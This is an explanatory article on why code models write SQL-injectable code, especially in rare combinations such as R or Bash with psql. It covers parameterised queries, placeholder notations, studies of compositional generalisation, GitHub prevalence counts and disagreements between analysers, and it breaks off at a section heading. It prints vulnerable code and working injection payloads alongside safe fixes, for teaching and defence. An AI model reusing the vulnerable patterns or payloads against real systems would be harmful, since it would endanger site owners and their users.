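# Why code models fail on unusual combinations of familiar languages and techniques: the case of SQL injection in generated web code

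## SQL injection, its standard defence, and how code models write queries

SQL injection is a software flaw that lets text supplied by a user run as part of a database command. Programs query most relational databases in SQL. A web application usually builds its SQL while it runs, combining a fixed part written by the programmer with a variable part from a form, a link or a cookie. If the program just pastes the two together, a visitor can write part of the command. The standard defence is decades old and takes about one line of code. Language models that write or edit programs (code models) can usually explain both the flaw and the defence, but they sometimes still write vulnerable code.

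An invented example gives the shape of the puzzle. A developer asks a code model what SQL injection is and gets a textbook answer. She asks for a login check in Python and gets a safe query. Then she asks for the same check as a small web service in R, a language that statisticians use far more than web developers do, and the reply contains this line:

```r
dbGetQuery(con, paste0("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '", name, "'"))
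```

The line runs, and it finds the right user when the visitor types an ordinary name. It is also vulnerable to SQL injection, although R's database interface accepts the safe form just as Python's does. The model had learned both the rule and the language but did not apply the rule here. Several explanations are possible, and some don't involve the combination at all. Distinguishing them takes some background on databases and a little on how the models work.

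### One query and one attack

Here is an unsafe login check in Python. The program has already hashed the password (turned it into a fixed-length code), so only the name is exactly what the visitor typed.

```python
query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
         "' AND password_hash = '" + pw_hash + "'")
cur.execute(query)
```

For the name `alice` this does what the programmer meant. Now let the visitor type `alice' --` instead. The database receives:

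```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password_hash = '9f2c...'
```

The visitor's quotation mark closes the string early, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line, including the password test, into a comment. The query therefore returns Alice's record, and the program logs the visitor in as Alice.

MITRE's *CWE-89* is the entry for this flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public catalogue of software weaknesses. It covers any program that builds an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the characters that could change the command. The consequences it lists include logging in as someone else and reading, altering or deleting data. Many database servers, though not Oracle's, accept several statements separated by semicolons, so an input can end the intended query and append a `DELETE`. On Microsoft's SQL Server, an injected query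 can also call a built-in function that runs operating-system commands.

The call to `cur.execute` is the sink, the point at which outside data can do harm. The string is harmless until this call runs it.

The obvious repair, removing or escaping quotation marks in the input, works badly. Numeric values in a query often have no quotation marks around them, so an attacker can change the query by entering `0 OR 1=1`, which contains none. Removing apostrophes also corrupts legitimate data, such as the name of a customer called O'Reilly in MITRE's example. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, lists escaping all user input as a defence in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* but strongly discourages it.

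### The parameterised query

The standard defence leaves the value out of the command altogether:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password_hash = ?",
            (name, pw_hash))
```

This is a parameterised query, in which the text contains placeholders and the values are sent separately as data. In PostgreSQL's extended query protocol, the server first parses the query text into a prepared statement, then binds values to the placeholders, and only then runs the statement. This order prevents injection because the server has already identified the commands, the column names and the end of the conditions before it binds `alice' --`, so it can treat that input only as a value. It looks for a user whose name is literally `alice' --`, finds none, and the login fails.

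Some drivers (the libraries that connect a program to a database) only imitate this separation of query text and values. In some configurations, PHP's PDO library escapes the values itself and sends the server one finished string, although the programmer's code looks the same either way. The guide *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements* recommends switching this behaviour off because it makes the protection depend on the driver's escaping instead of the separation.

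Binding also works only for values. A placeholder cannot stand for a table or column name, or for the sort keywords `ASC` and `DESC`, because these are part of the query's structure, which the server must know to parse it. This limit affects ordinary web code, since many web tables let users sort by clicking a column heading. A programmer who writes `ORDER BY ?` typically gets a query that sorts by a constant, which leaves the rows unsorted. The quick fix is to paste the column name into the SQL string, which makes injection possible again.

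In *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations*, Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues report that they know of no public implementation of prepared statements that accepts a placeholder for an identifier, meaning the name of a table, column or similar object. One of their examples is a PHP program that appends the visitor's choice of sort order to the query and then passes the result to `prepare`. The program uses the recommended function but is still injectable, because the visitor's input is already part of the query when `prepare` is called. An attacker who enters `, SLEEP(1000)` stalls the database for 1,000 seconds. They found that 153 (8.6%) of the 1,775 public vulnerability reports on SQL injection from 2022 were of this kind.

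The right defence here is an allow-list. The program compares the visitor's choice with a fixed set of permitted column names and uses its own copy of the matching name. For sort order, OWASP suggests converting the input to a true-or-false value that selects `ASC` or `DESC`, so that no text from the visitor reaches the query. The rule "always use placeholders" doesn't cover these cases, so a model that can reproduce it may still be unable to write a safe query for a sortable table.

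### The same rule in different notations

The safe form also differs between drivers. *Python Database API Specification v2.0* (Lemburg, 2001), which defines the common interface for Python's database modules, allows five styles of placeholder. A contributor to *API 3.0 limiting paramstyle*, a thread on DB-SIG, the mailing list for Python database modules, explained that the databases' client libraries already used different placeholders, and a Python module that kept the native style could pass the query through unchanged. PHP's *pg_query_params* function numbers its placeholders, and the Python Wiki notes that SQL Server marks them with an at sign.

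| Interface | Placeholder for a value |
|---|---|
| Python, `sqlite3` module | `?` or `:name` |
| Python, Psycopg driver for PostgreSQL | `%s` or `%(name)s` |
| PHP, `pg_query_params` for PostgreSQL | `$1`, `$2` |
| Java, JDBC | `?` |
| Java, Hibernate | `:name` |
| SQL Server | `@name` |

PostgreSQL appears twice with two notations, so knowing the database is not enough to know the placeholder. Psycopg's is the most treacherous, because `%s` is also Python's old notation for inserting text into a string. These two lines differ by very little:

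```python
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)    # injectable
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))    # safe
```

In the injectable line, Python builds the finished string before passing it to the driver, while the safe line passes the query text and the value as separate arguments. Psycopg's *Passing parameters to SQL queries* lists other mistakes to avoid, including putting quotation marks around the placeholder, using anything other than `%s` for a number, and passing a single value without putting it in a sequence. The comma in `(name,)` makes it a sequence.

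Most mistakes in a parameterized query cause a visible error. For example, using `%s` as the placeholder in a `sqlite3` query stops the program. A concatenated query works with every driver in the table as long as nobody types an apostrophe, and it looks much the same in every language because the programmer just closes the string and adds the variable. Programmers can therefore carry the unsafe habit to a new language without learning anything, whereas the safe one requires them to learn a new detail each time. There is reason to suspect the same is true of models that learned from people's code.

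### Frameworks, mappers and raw queries

Many web programmers write little SQL. They work in a framework, a library that supplies the structure of a web application, such as Django for Python or Express for JavaScript. Django includes an object-relational mapper, a layer that presents database tables as classes in the programming language and generates the SQL. Express doesn't include one, so the developer chooses whether to add a mapper or a plain database driver. The two frameworks therefore start with different levels of protection against SQL injection.

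A mapper normally binds the values it receives. It also normally offers a way round itself, for queries that its own vocabulary cannot express:

```python
User.objects.filter(name=name)                                     # mapper binds
User.objects.raw("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", [name])    # raw, safe
User.objects.raw("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)   # injectable
```

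The `raw` call is a sink like `cur.execute`, and so is the `text()` function in SQLAlchemy, another widely used Python library. Hibernate, a mapper for Java, has its own query language, and OWASP shows that concatenating input into that language also allows injection. MITRE lists the Hibernate case separately as CWE-564. It therefore qualifies its advice on mappers, saying they can protect well "if used properly". Dennis and colleagues add that the SQL a mapper builds is not always sound either.

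Programmers write raw queries for awkward tasks, such as an unusual report, a search across many tables or a call to a function that only one database has. The built-in protection therefore tends to be missing from less routine tasks.

### How a code model produces a query

A code model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few punctuation marks. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text that includes public source code. At each position the training procedure compares the network's prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the network to make that token more likely. In symbols, it lowers the sum

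−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it. Nothing in this formula refers to security. If a training file contains an injectable query, the injectable continuation is the correct prediction for that file, and a good deal of public code is like that (Dennis and colleagues classified 91% of the PHP files in their GitHub sample as concatenating SQL).

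The network produced by this stage continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Developers then tune it on instructions paired with good answers, and usually also reward answers that human or automatic graders prefer, or programs that pass tests. Whether this second stage favours safe code depends on what the graders and tests check. For example, the concatenated query and the parameterised one both pass a test that logs in as `alice` with the right password.

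To write a program, the model produces one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes probabilities again for the longer text. Suppose a Python answer has got as far as this:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 
```

If the next token is `?`, the values will almost certainly follow as a second argument. If it is a single quotation mark, the most likely continuation closes the string and adds the variable. The choice can come even earlier. In Python, an `f` before the opening quotation mark lets the programmer write variables directly into the string, so a model that has produced that `f` is more likely to write the unsafe form before any SQL has appeared. No step in this process requires the model to use what it would say if asked about injection. That knowledge affects the query only by shifting the probabilities at these few positions, which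 also depend on surrounding text such as the language, the library imported at the top of the file, and the style of the existing code.

Many current models write out their reasoning before the code, and coding agents run the program, read the error messages and revise. Both give the model chances to catch a bad query that it wouldn't have in a single pass. Error messages help little here, though, because an injectable query raises none in normal use.

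### What counts as a combination failure

A combination of language, library and technique is unusual if it is rare in public code even though each part is common. Examples include login checks written in R and Bash scripts that answer web requests from a database.

A combination failure occurs when a model handles each part of a task correctly on its own but fails on the joint task more often than its error rates on the parts predict. For example, a hypothetical model might write working database code in R in 95% of attempts and parameterise its queries in Python in 90%. If the two kinds of error are independent, 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of its attempts in R should be both working and safe, and 14.5% should fail. The two ordinary error rates would therefore explain a 15% failure rate, but a 40% rate would leave about 25 percentage points that might be combination failures. Independence is a simplifying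 and shaky assumption, but some baseline is needed to distinguish combination failures from ordinary errors.

The same insecure line of R can have simpler causes. The model may not have learned the rule that values should be passed as query parameters, in which case it will also explain the rule incorrectly. It may be too poor at R to write any working database call. Or it may concatenate just as often in Python, in which case the fault is not specific to R. Sortable columns are a separate problem, because a column name can't be passed as a query parameter in any language, so the usual rule doesn't work there.

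The hardest case to classify is a model that knows to use parameterised queries and writes good R, but has never learned that R's `dbGetQuery` takes a `params` argument. This is a combination failure if we count only the rule and the language as parts, but ignorance of a part if we count the driver's notation as a third. Both classifications are valid, but dividing the task into more parts leaves fewer errors to attribute to the combination. Any claim to have found a combination failure therefore depends on which parts the researchers tested separately.

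## Why a model may fail at a combination whose parts it knows

A Bash script that answers web requests from a PostgreSQL database has three familiar parts: Bash (the command language of most Linux machines), SQL, and the rule against pasting a visitor's text into a query. Public text contains many examples of each, but few of the line of code that combines them safely. A model may therefore know all three parts and still get that line wrong.

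### A Bash script that queries PostgreSQL

Bash programs usually reach PostgreSQL through psql, its command-line client. A web server can run a Bash script for each request and pass it whatever follows the question mark in the address, in a variable called `QUERY_STRING`. This script answers an address ending in `?name=alice`:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
name=${QUERY_STRING#name=}             # keep what follows "name="
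name=${name//+/ }                      # addresses use + for a space
printf -v name '%b' "${name//%/\\x}"   # and %27 for an apostrophe

echo "Content-Type: text/plain"
echo
psql -d shop -At -c "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '$name'"
```

The `-c` option gives psql a command to run. Bash replaces `$name` with the visitor's text before psql starts, so neither psql nor the server can tell which part the programmer wrote. If the visitor enters `x'; DELETE FROM users; --`, the server receives:

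```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'x'; DELETE FROM users; --'
```

According to the reference page for PostgreSQL's *psql*, `-c` sends its whole string as a single request even when the string contains several commands. The server therefore runs both commands, which empties the `users` table if the script's database account has permission to delete rows.

The safe version changes only the last command:

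```bash
psql -d shop -At -v name="$name" <<'SQL'
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = :'name';
SQL
```

Here `-v` stores the visitor's text in a psql variable. The lines between the two `SQL` markers form a here-document, which Bash passes to psql as input. When psql reaches `:'name'`, it inserts the value as a quoted string and doubles any apostrophe inside, so the attack becomes the harmless string `'x''; DELETE FROM users; --'`.

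Strictly speaking, this is escaping by the client and not a parameterised query, because the server still receives one finished string. Recent versions of psql can also send real parameters with the `\bind` command, which supplies values for the placeholders `$1`, `$2` and so on. But in a Bash script, `$1` already means the script's first argument, and Bash replaces the placeholder before psql receives the query unless the here-document's opening marker is quoted. The marker is unquoted in the here-document example on PostgreSQL's page.

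Several other ways of writing the query look just as reasonable:

| Form of the query | Result |
|---|---|
| `-c` with `name = '$name'` | Finds Alice; injectable |
| `-v` and `-c` with `name = :'name'` | Syntax error at the colon |
| `-v` and a here-document with `name = ':name'` | Runs, but looks for a user called `:name` |
| `-v` and a here-document with `name = :name` | Error for `alice`; injectable |
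| `-v` and a here-document with `name = :'name'` | Finds Alice; safe |

The syntax error in the second row occurs because `-c` accepts only a single backslash command or SQL that the server can parse unaided. Substituting variables is psql's job, and psql doesn't do it with `-c`, so the server receives `:'name'` unchanged. The person who posted *Postgres command-line variable substitution error*, a question on the programming site Codidact, had read about both options in the manual and still got this error.

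For the third row, *Re: psql \set variables in crosstab queries?* (Lane, 2023) reproduces a user's quotation from the manual, which says that psql does not substitute variables inside quoted literals. psql also does not report misspelt variable names. It replaces a name only if a variable of that name is set, because colons can legally appear in SQL, according to the manual passage in *Re: Command Line option misunderstanding*.

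People have trouble with this too. In 2012 a developer asked on PostgreSQL's mailing list how to call psql from Bash so that it would escape variables, as libraries in other languages do. Davis (2012), in *Re: Escaping psql --variable*, referred him to the manual's section on interpolation. Postgres.ai's guide, *how to use variables in psql scripts*, calls the notation "quite strange" and warns that it may take time to memorise.

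Only two of the five forms find Alice, and one of those is injectable. A programmer who combines `-v` with `-c`, sees the syntax error and makes the shortest fix will probably write `'$name'`, and the script will then pass its test. A coding agent that revises until the program runs could easily make the same fix.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Suppose a code model explains injection correctly and writes safe Python but still writes the injectable script. Its training text may have contained plenty of Bash, psql and security advice but almost no Bash web scripts that use `:'name'`. The model would then have to construct the safe line from its parts, and it might fail.

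Alternatively, the training text may have contained many Bash scripts that query databases, most of which pasted the value directly into the SQL. The model would then have learned the combination from insecure examples. This explanation doesn't require the combination to be rare, so it applies equally to a popular language whose programmers often make the same mistake.

The model may write injectable code because the request didn't mention security. The developer asked for a script that finds a user, and the injectable script does that. If the model writes defensive code mainly when asked, the same error should appear about as often in Python.

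Perhaps psql's interface is just awkward. Python's database drivers take the value as an extra argument to a call the programmer has to make anyway, while psql needs another option, a here-document and odd punctuation. Many competent people in a hurry would skip those steps.

The last possible explanation is that getting the program to run may leave the model with too little capacity to make the query safe. A Bash web script needs a correct header, correct decoding and correct shell quoting to work at all. This is the vaguest of the five explanations, since there is no agreed measure of how much of a network's capacity a task takes up. It is more concrete for models that reason in writing, because they have a limited number of tokens.

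Each explanation, acting alone, makes different predictions about four changes that an experimenter could make:

| Explanation | Security reminder in the prompt | Rarer combination | Safer library | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint examples are missing | More attempts at the safe form, many of them broken | More failures | Helps only if its safe form is familiar | Helps if the model combines skills better |
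| Insecure examples dominate | Helps if the model also learned the safe form | No effect unless the share of insecure code changes | Helps if people mostly use it safely | Little help without different data or tuning |
| The prompt never asked | Removes most failures | No effect | Helps if it is safe by default | Little help unless training made safety the default |
| No short safe call exists | More safe code, but longer and more often broken | No effect while the interface stays the same | Removes most failures | Some help |
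| The unfamiliar stack takes up capacity | Little help, and possibly fewer working programs | More failures | Helps if it makes the program simpler | Large help |

Here "stack" means the set of languages, libraries and server software on which a program runs.

The column for stronger models is the least useful. A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in data, size and tuning, so a falling error rate is consistent with nearly every explanation in the table. Rarity is only slightly better evidence, because rare combinations tend to have clumsy interfaces as well as few examples. A higher error rate in Bash than in Python could therefore support three of the explanations.

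A better test is to put the one relevant line of documentation in the prompt. If the model fails only because it has never seen `:'name'` in use, that line should prevent most of its errors, but a model overloaded by the rest of the script should still make many of them. Comparing this prompt with one that reminds the model to prevent injection without showing the notation also shows whether the model lacked the notation or only needed a reminder.

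### How combinations outgrow examples

If a model has seen no examples of the parts used together, it depends on compositional generalisation. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) defines this as a measure of how well a learner can produce and interpret new, permissible combinations of pieces it has already learned. In the Bash script, the pieces are the `-v` option, the here-document and psql's quoting rule.

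More training data can't remove the need for this ability, because combinations multiply too quickly. The number of ways to choose k skills out of N is

N! / (k! (N − k)!)

which grows roughly as the k-th power of N. With 101 skills there are 5,050 pairs, 166,650 triples and about 79 million sets of five. Web programming gets there just as fast. Twenty languages with eight database interfaces each, thirty kinds of task and twenty-five common weaknesses would make 120,000 combinations.

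A large training set has room for 120,000 examples, but public code is spread very unevenly. If ten million files query a database, one in a thousand of them is a Bash script, and one in a hundred of those scripts uses a psql variable safely, there are 100 safe examples among 10,000 Bash scripts. If most of the other 9,900 scripts paste values into the query, the model is trained on few good examples and many bad ones, so two of the five explanations hold at once.

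Yu and colleagues designed Skill-Mix to test how well models handle combinations they have probably never seen. It uses 101 language skills, including rhetorical devices and types of reasoning. Each has its own Wikipedia entry, so a model will have seen every skill separately. The model is given k skills and a topic, all chosen at random, and must write a short text that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences (one sentence if k is 1). This limit prevents the model from giving each skill its own sentence. Another model grades the text.

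Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, report that in the original evaluation GPT-4 combined five or six skills reasonably well, while no other model reached 15% on combinations of three. To find out whether smaller models could learn to combine skills, they further trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 13,957 short texts by GPT-4 that each showed one, two or three skills. All 101 skills appeared alone in these texts, but only 53 literary and rhetorical skills appeared together. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of the other 48, in areas such as logic and common sense.

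After this training, LLaMA's success rate with three of the held-out skills rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral's from 8% to 49%. The intermediate results for LLaMA are more informative:

| Texts used for further training | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Single skills only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
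| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Practice on single skills nearly doubled the success rate on single skills but hardly changed it on three. Under the independence baseline from the login example, a model that succeeds 87% of the time on each skill should succeed on three in 0.87³ = 66% of attempts, but it succeeded in only 5%. Even in the bottom row, the baseline is 88% and the result is 37%. Some of this gap comes from the length limit, since fitting three skills into two sentences is harder than fitting one skill into one, but the limit alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 61 percentage points.

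Practice with some combinations carried over to others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a more general skill of combining things, and their results with Claude 3 Opus as the grader instead of GPT-4 supported this. If the same holds for code, a model trained on safe queries in twenty languages might do better in a twenty-first. But the gain was limited, and LLaMA still combined five held-out skills in only 2% of attempts.

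Results on mathematical problems are less encouraging. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills. Each training problem required only one skill from the pair. In one pair, the skills were finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and the test that combined them asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

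After training, accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, and on one kind of geometry problem it rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. Accuracy on problems that combined skills rose much less, typically by around 6 points, and the example with polynomials didn't improve at all. Combinations of closely related skills improved more, by 7.5 and 15 points for the two best pairs, but replacing one skill in a pair with a neighbouring one reduced these gains.

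OMEGA probably overstates the difficulty of writing a safe query. Sun and colleagues chose joint problems that a solver can't finish by applying one skill after the other, but a programmer can write the query first and then move the value out of it. The training also didn't always teach the individual skills. Accuracy on one pattern-matching skill rose only from 6% to 22%, so failure on joint problems that need that skill is weak evidence about whether the model can combine skills.

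Another experiment more closely resembles the case of the insecure script. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models prompts containing examples of two simple operations, then asked them to apply both together. In one of the nine tasks, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words", so the right answer to `* Rich Humble #` is "Proud Poor". The prompts also included varying numbers of examples that combined the two operations.

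Accuracy rose with more examples that combined the two operations, but generally fell with more examples of the single operations. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each operation went from 2 to 30. The wrong answers show that this happened because the models often carried out only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. The models also relied more on the symbols than on what the example words showed.

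A script that queries the database correctly but breaks the rule about visitors' text is wrong in the same way. This suggests a risk when a model edits an existing project, because the surrounding files may be full of database calls with fixed text, which are examples of querying a database but not of handling visitors' text safely. The analogy is loose, however, because the models in Liu and colleagues' study could learn the symbols' meanings only from the prompt, whereas a code model has usually learned about injection in training.

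Some combinations also need more reworking than others. Petty and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models translated sentences into a formal notation. The models were right about 90% of the time when a known word appeared in a new grammatical position, but almost never when a known structure appeared in a new position. Moving from Python's `sqlite3` to another driver with a `?` placeholder resembles the easier case, while moving to psql resembles the harder one because the value is passed through a variable instead of in the query call.

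The same researchers trained models of about 374 million parameters on different proportions of code and English. They found that more code improved compositional generalisation when the output had a formal structure. They had expected this because source code repeatedly recombines a limited set of names and functions. A code model may therefore be better at combining parts than experiments on general language models suggest.

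All these models are much weaker than the ones developers use in 2026. According to Zhao and colleagues, a theory by Arora and Goyal predicts that larger models can combine more skills, though the number grows slowly. The low success rates are therefore poor forecasts for current systems. The finding more likely to last is that a model can handle the parts but fail at the combination, and that training on one may not improve the other.

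A model could score perfectly on laboratory tests of combined skills and still write insecure code. Skill-Mix lists every required skill in the prompt, whereas a developer who asks for a login page rarely mentions injection. The laboratory tasks therefore can't test whether a model fails because nobody asked for security. They also mark an answer wrong if either skill is missing, but in ordinary programming a page can appear to work without protection against injection. Finally, the tasks seldom include a common wrong answer, whereas people have written code vulnerable to SQL injection millions of times.

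### Insecure examples in public code

The best count of that wrong answer comes from *Measuring the Absolute and Relative Prevalence of SQL Concatenations and SQL-Identifier Injections* by Momeni, Laverghetta and colleagues, the journal version of the GitHub study by Dennis and colleagues. Momeni's team searched GitHub for files that call a library function for running SQL, such as Java's `executeQuery`, and collected 4,762,175 files from 944,316 projects. Removing duplicates and files without any SQL left about 2.9 million. A program then looked for SQL statements that the code builds by concatenation, including variables written directly into a string.

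| Language | Unique files containing SQL | Files with at least one concatenated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 1,273,078 | 42.5% |
| PHP | 1,083,294 | 91.1% |
| C# | 526,921 | 56.4% |
| All three | 2,883,293 | 63.3% |

The percentages are measured per file, so they exaggerate how often programmers concatenate queries. A file with ten queries counts if any one is concatenated. If each query independently had a 9% chance of being concatenated, 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%, of ten-query files would count. The classifier was also correct in only 93.4% of cases in a manual check of 385 files per language. Some of its errors were false positives, caused by text in comments and error messages that looked like SQL.

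Many of the concatenated statements are harmless. The added value may be a constant or may have passed an allow-list, or the function may never run. Momeni and colleagues examined 88 web applications from their sample and exploited 20 of them through a concatenated identifier. They also noticed 25 other applications open to injection by other routes. Those attacks required a web application, a reachable line and outside input, so the 63.3% is not a vulnerability rate.

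Whether an SQL statement has a harmless constant or a visitor's name pasted into it matters less for training, because a model learns the same pattern from both. The file-level count is therefore more relevant to what a model learns than to how many websites are open to attack.

PHP stands out partly because of its syntax. A PHP programmer can write `$name` inside a double-quoted string, and about 83% of the PHP files built SQL that way. Well under 1% of the Java files did, because Java programmers joined strings with a plus sign instead. Bash also allows variables inside double-quoted strings, which gives some reason to expect similar habits there. But the study did not count Bash, and three languages are too few to separate the effect of syntax from the effects of a language's age, teaching material or users.

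Teaching material probably contributes to these failures. One study compared tutorial code with 64,415 PHP files on GitHub and identified 117 vulnerabilities. If programmers copy code from a bad tutorial into many projects, the tutorial's mistake appears many times in the training data of a model trained on those projects.

PHP also helps to separate two of the explanations. It is common in web work, and about 96,000 of the PHP files in the count concatenated nothing, though some of those have no outside values to pass. A model that writes injectable PHP can hardly be doing so because it saw too few joint examples, but the bad examples could still outweigh the good ones. Experiments that vary the language and framework bear directly on this, although differences between the languages' libraries complicate the comparison.

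The GitHub figures show that copying the most common practice is a poor way to write safe code in PHP and not a very good way in Java or C#. They don't describe any particular model's training data, because model developers filter the code they collect. Tuning and the surrounding code also affect what a model writes.

### Awkward interfaces and unfamiliar stacks

Sortable tables lack the usual short safe call because a placeholder can't stand for a column name. Momeni and colleagues note that the documentation of node-postgres, a PostgreSQL library for JavaScript, recommends a separate package for such names, node-pg-format. That package was last changed in 2017, and its repository was archived in 2022. Even if a model has learned the rule perfectly, it still has to write an allow-list here or depend on an abandoned package.

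WordPress, the publishing system behind many PHP sites, shows how a lack of examples can remain after an interface problem is fixed. Despite its name, its `prepare` function escapes values and doesn't create a prepared statement. Version 6.2 added `%i`, a placeholder for identifiers, so a short call can now handle the sortable column. But the main documentation page for the database class lists only the older placeholders, and several tutorials also omit `%i`. A model trained mostly on that material might still concatenate the column name, though the alternative has existed for years. Adding a line about `%i` to the prompt would show whether missing knowledge was the cause.

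The effect of an unfamiliar stack is harder to isolate, because the examples, the interface and the difficulty all change together. Experimenters could get around this by deliberately altering a language. For example, they could keep Python and its usual web framework but invent a database driver that uses the placeholder `@@`, and describe it in the prompt. The safe call would be as short as any real one, and no public file would contain a good or bad example of it. Concatenation would still work. If the model used `@@` correctly when asked for security but concatenated otherwise, the likely cause would be that the prompt hadn't mentioned security. If it tried to use the placeholder and got it wrong, the problem would be in applying a new notation.

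To test for overload, the experimenter would instead keep a well-known driver, for which the model has written the safe line thousands of times, and vary the web framework around it. If injectable queries became more common among working programs as the framework became less familiar, that would be good evidence that writing the rest of the program interfered with writing a safe query. Programs that don't work should be excluded because they could make a general failure to write the program look like a specific failure of security.

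## How vulnerable code is detected and how a combination failure is scored

All of these experiments require judging whether each generated program works and whether it is open to injection. The usual ways to judge security are static analysis, code review and exploit tests, which often give different results for the same code.

### Three judgements of one query

Take a page that removes an address from a mailing list, a task that several benchmarks include. A model might write this:

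```python
email = request.args.get("email")
db = sqlite3.connect("users.db")
db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
db.commit()
```

A static analyser examines the program without running it. The simplest kind searches for a pattern, such as an SQL string joined to a variable, and flags the third line. More elaborate analysers use taint analysis, which treats the value from `request.args.get` as untrusted, follows it through the program, and reports a flaw if it reaches a known sink without passing through a defence the analyser recognises.

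Pattern search would also flag the line if `email` were a harmless constant. Taint analysis avoids that mistake but may raise a false alarm if the programmer wrote a custom check that the tool doesn't recognise. It can also lose track of a value. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a Python function that decodes a visitor's login token with a routine that can run arbitrary code. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, reported nothing because its tracking broke at a `try` block, while the Python analyser Bandit and the language model GPT-4o both flagged the function.

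A human reviewer would easily spot the flaw in the mailing-list page, but one who saw only a function that receives `email` as an argument would have to guess whether the calling code had already checked it. Manual review is also slow, which is the reason *In Need of 'Pair' Review* (Pearce, 2022) gives for using CodeQL on Copilot's output. Language models review faster but raise many false alarms. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) checked 44 programs by hand and found a false-positive rate of nearly 50% for two model reviewers. For example, one model reported that sensitive information leaked through the log of a program that had no log.

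An exploit test runs the page on a scratch database and sends it a crafted address, such as `' OR '1'='1`. The database then receives:

```sql
DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

This deletes every row, so the test only has to count the rows afterwards. The result is hard to dispute, but a pass shows only that one attack failed. If the tester had sent `x'; DROP TABLE users; --` instead, Python's `sqlite3` would not have run two statements in one call, so the table would have survived and the injectable page would have passed.

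Pearce also distinguishes vulnerable code from exploitable code. If a filter in front of the page rejects every address with an apostrophe, the query is still badly built, although this attack can't reach it. An analyser would probably flag the page while an exploit test would pass it, and both results would be reasonable.

### How much the judges disagree

Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, collected 130 Python prompts, each designed to tempt a model into one particular weakness. They gave the prompts to GitHub Copilot and to InCoder, an open model, and counted the programs in which each method found the intended weakness:

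| Model | CodeQL | Bandit | Inspection by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 24 (18.46%) | 14 (10.77%) | 96 (73.84%) |
| InCoder | 20 (15.38%) | 12 (9.23%) | 88 (67.69%) |

CodeQL therefore found at most a quarter of the Copilot programs that the researchers judged vulnerable, even though 36 of the prompts came from examples in CodeQL's own documentation. The inspection figures could be too high, because the researchers knew which weakness to look for in each program. They also didn't require the programs to work. Only two of the prompts concerned SQL injection, one of the weaknesses that analysers cover best, so CodeQL may do much better on the mailing-list page than these totals suggest.

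A comparison on newer code supports that guess. Cocenzo and Bento, in *Security by Default?*, ran three analysers on 630 programs that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini wrote in 2026 for seven small web tasks in Python, JavaScript and PHP. For half of the programs, the researchers had the model criticise and revise its first answer. They then compared the tools' verdicts on whether each program had any vulnerability:

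| Tools | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep and CodeQL | 69.10% | 0.1559 |
| SonarQube and CodeQL | 25.13% | −0.1411 |
| SonarQube and Semgrep | 16.33% | −0.2101 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two unrelated judges would reach if they flagged programs at the same rates as the tools. For Semgrep and CodeQL, pₑ works out at about 63%, so 69% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges, was −0.2827 for the three tools together, which is worse than chance. Much of this came from the free edition of SonarQube, which doesn't do taint analysis and found no injection flaws of any kind.

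The other two tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, reported nearly the same number of SQL injection cases. Each reported eight in ChatGPT's JavaScript before revision, and the only other case was Semgrep's report of one in Claude's revised Python. The matching totals don't prove that both tools flagged the same eight programs, but most of their disagreement evidently concerned other weaknesses.

Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern in programs from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that they had further trained to write secure code. CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and a third analyser, Bearer, 65.4%. Bearer flagged weak cryptography most often, in 200 cases, so the gap partly reflects which flaws each tool checks for. But each analyser also missed between 12 and 19 vulnerable programs among the 44 that the researchers checked by hand.

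### Why missed flaws can make a rare stack look safe

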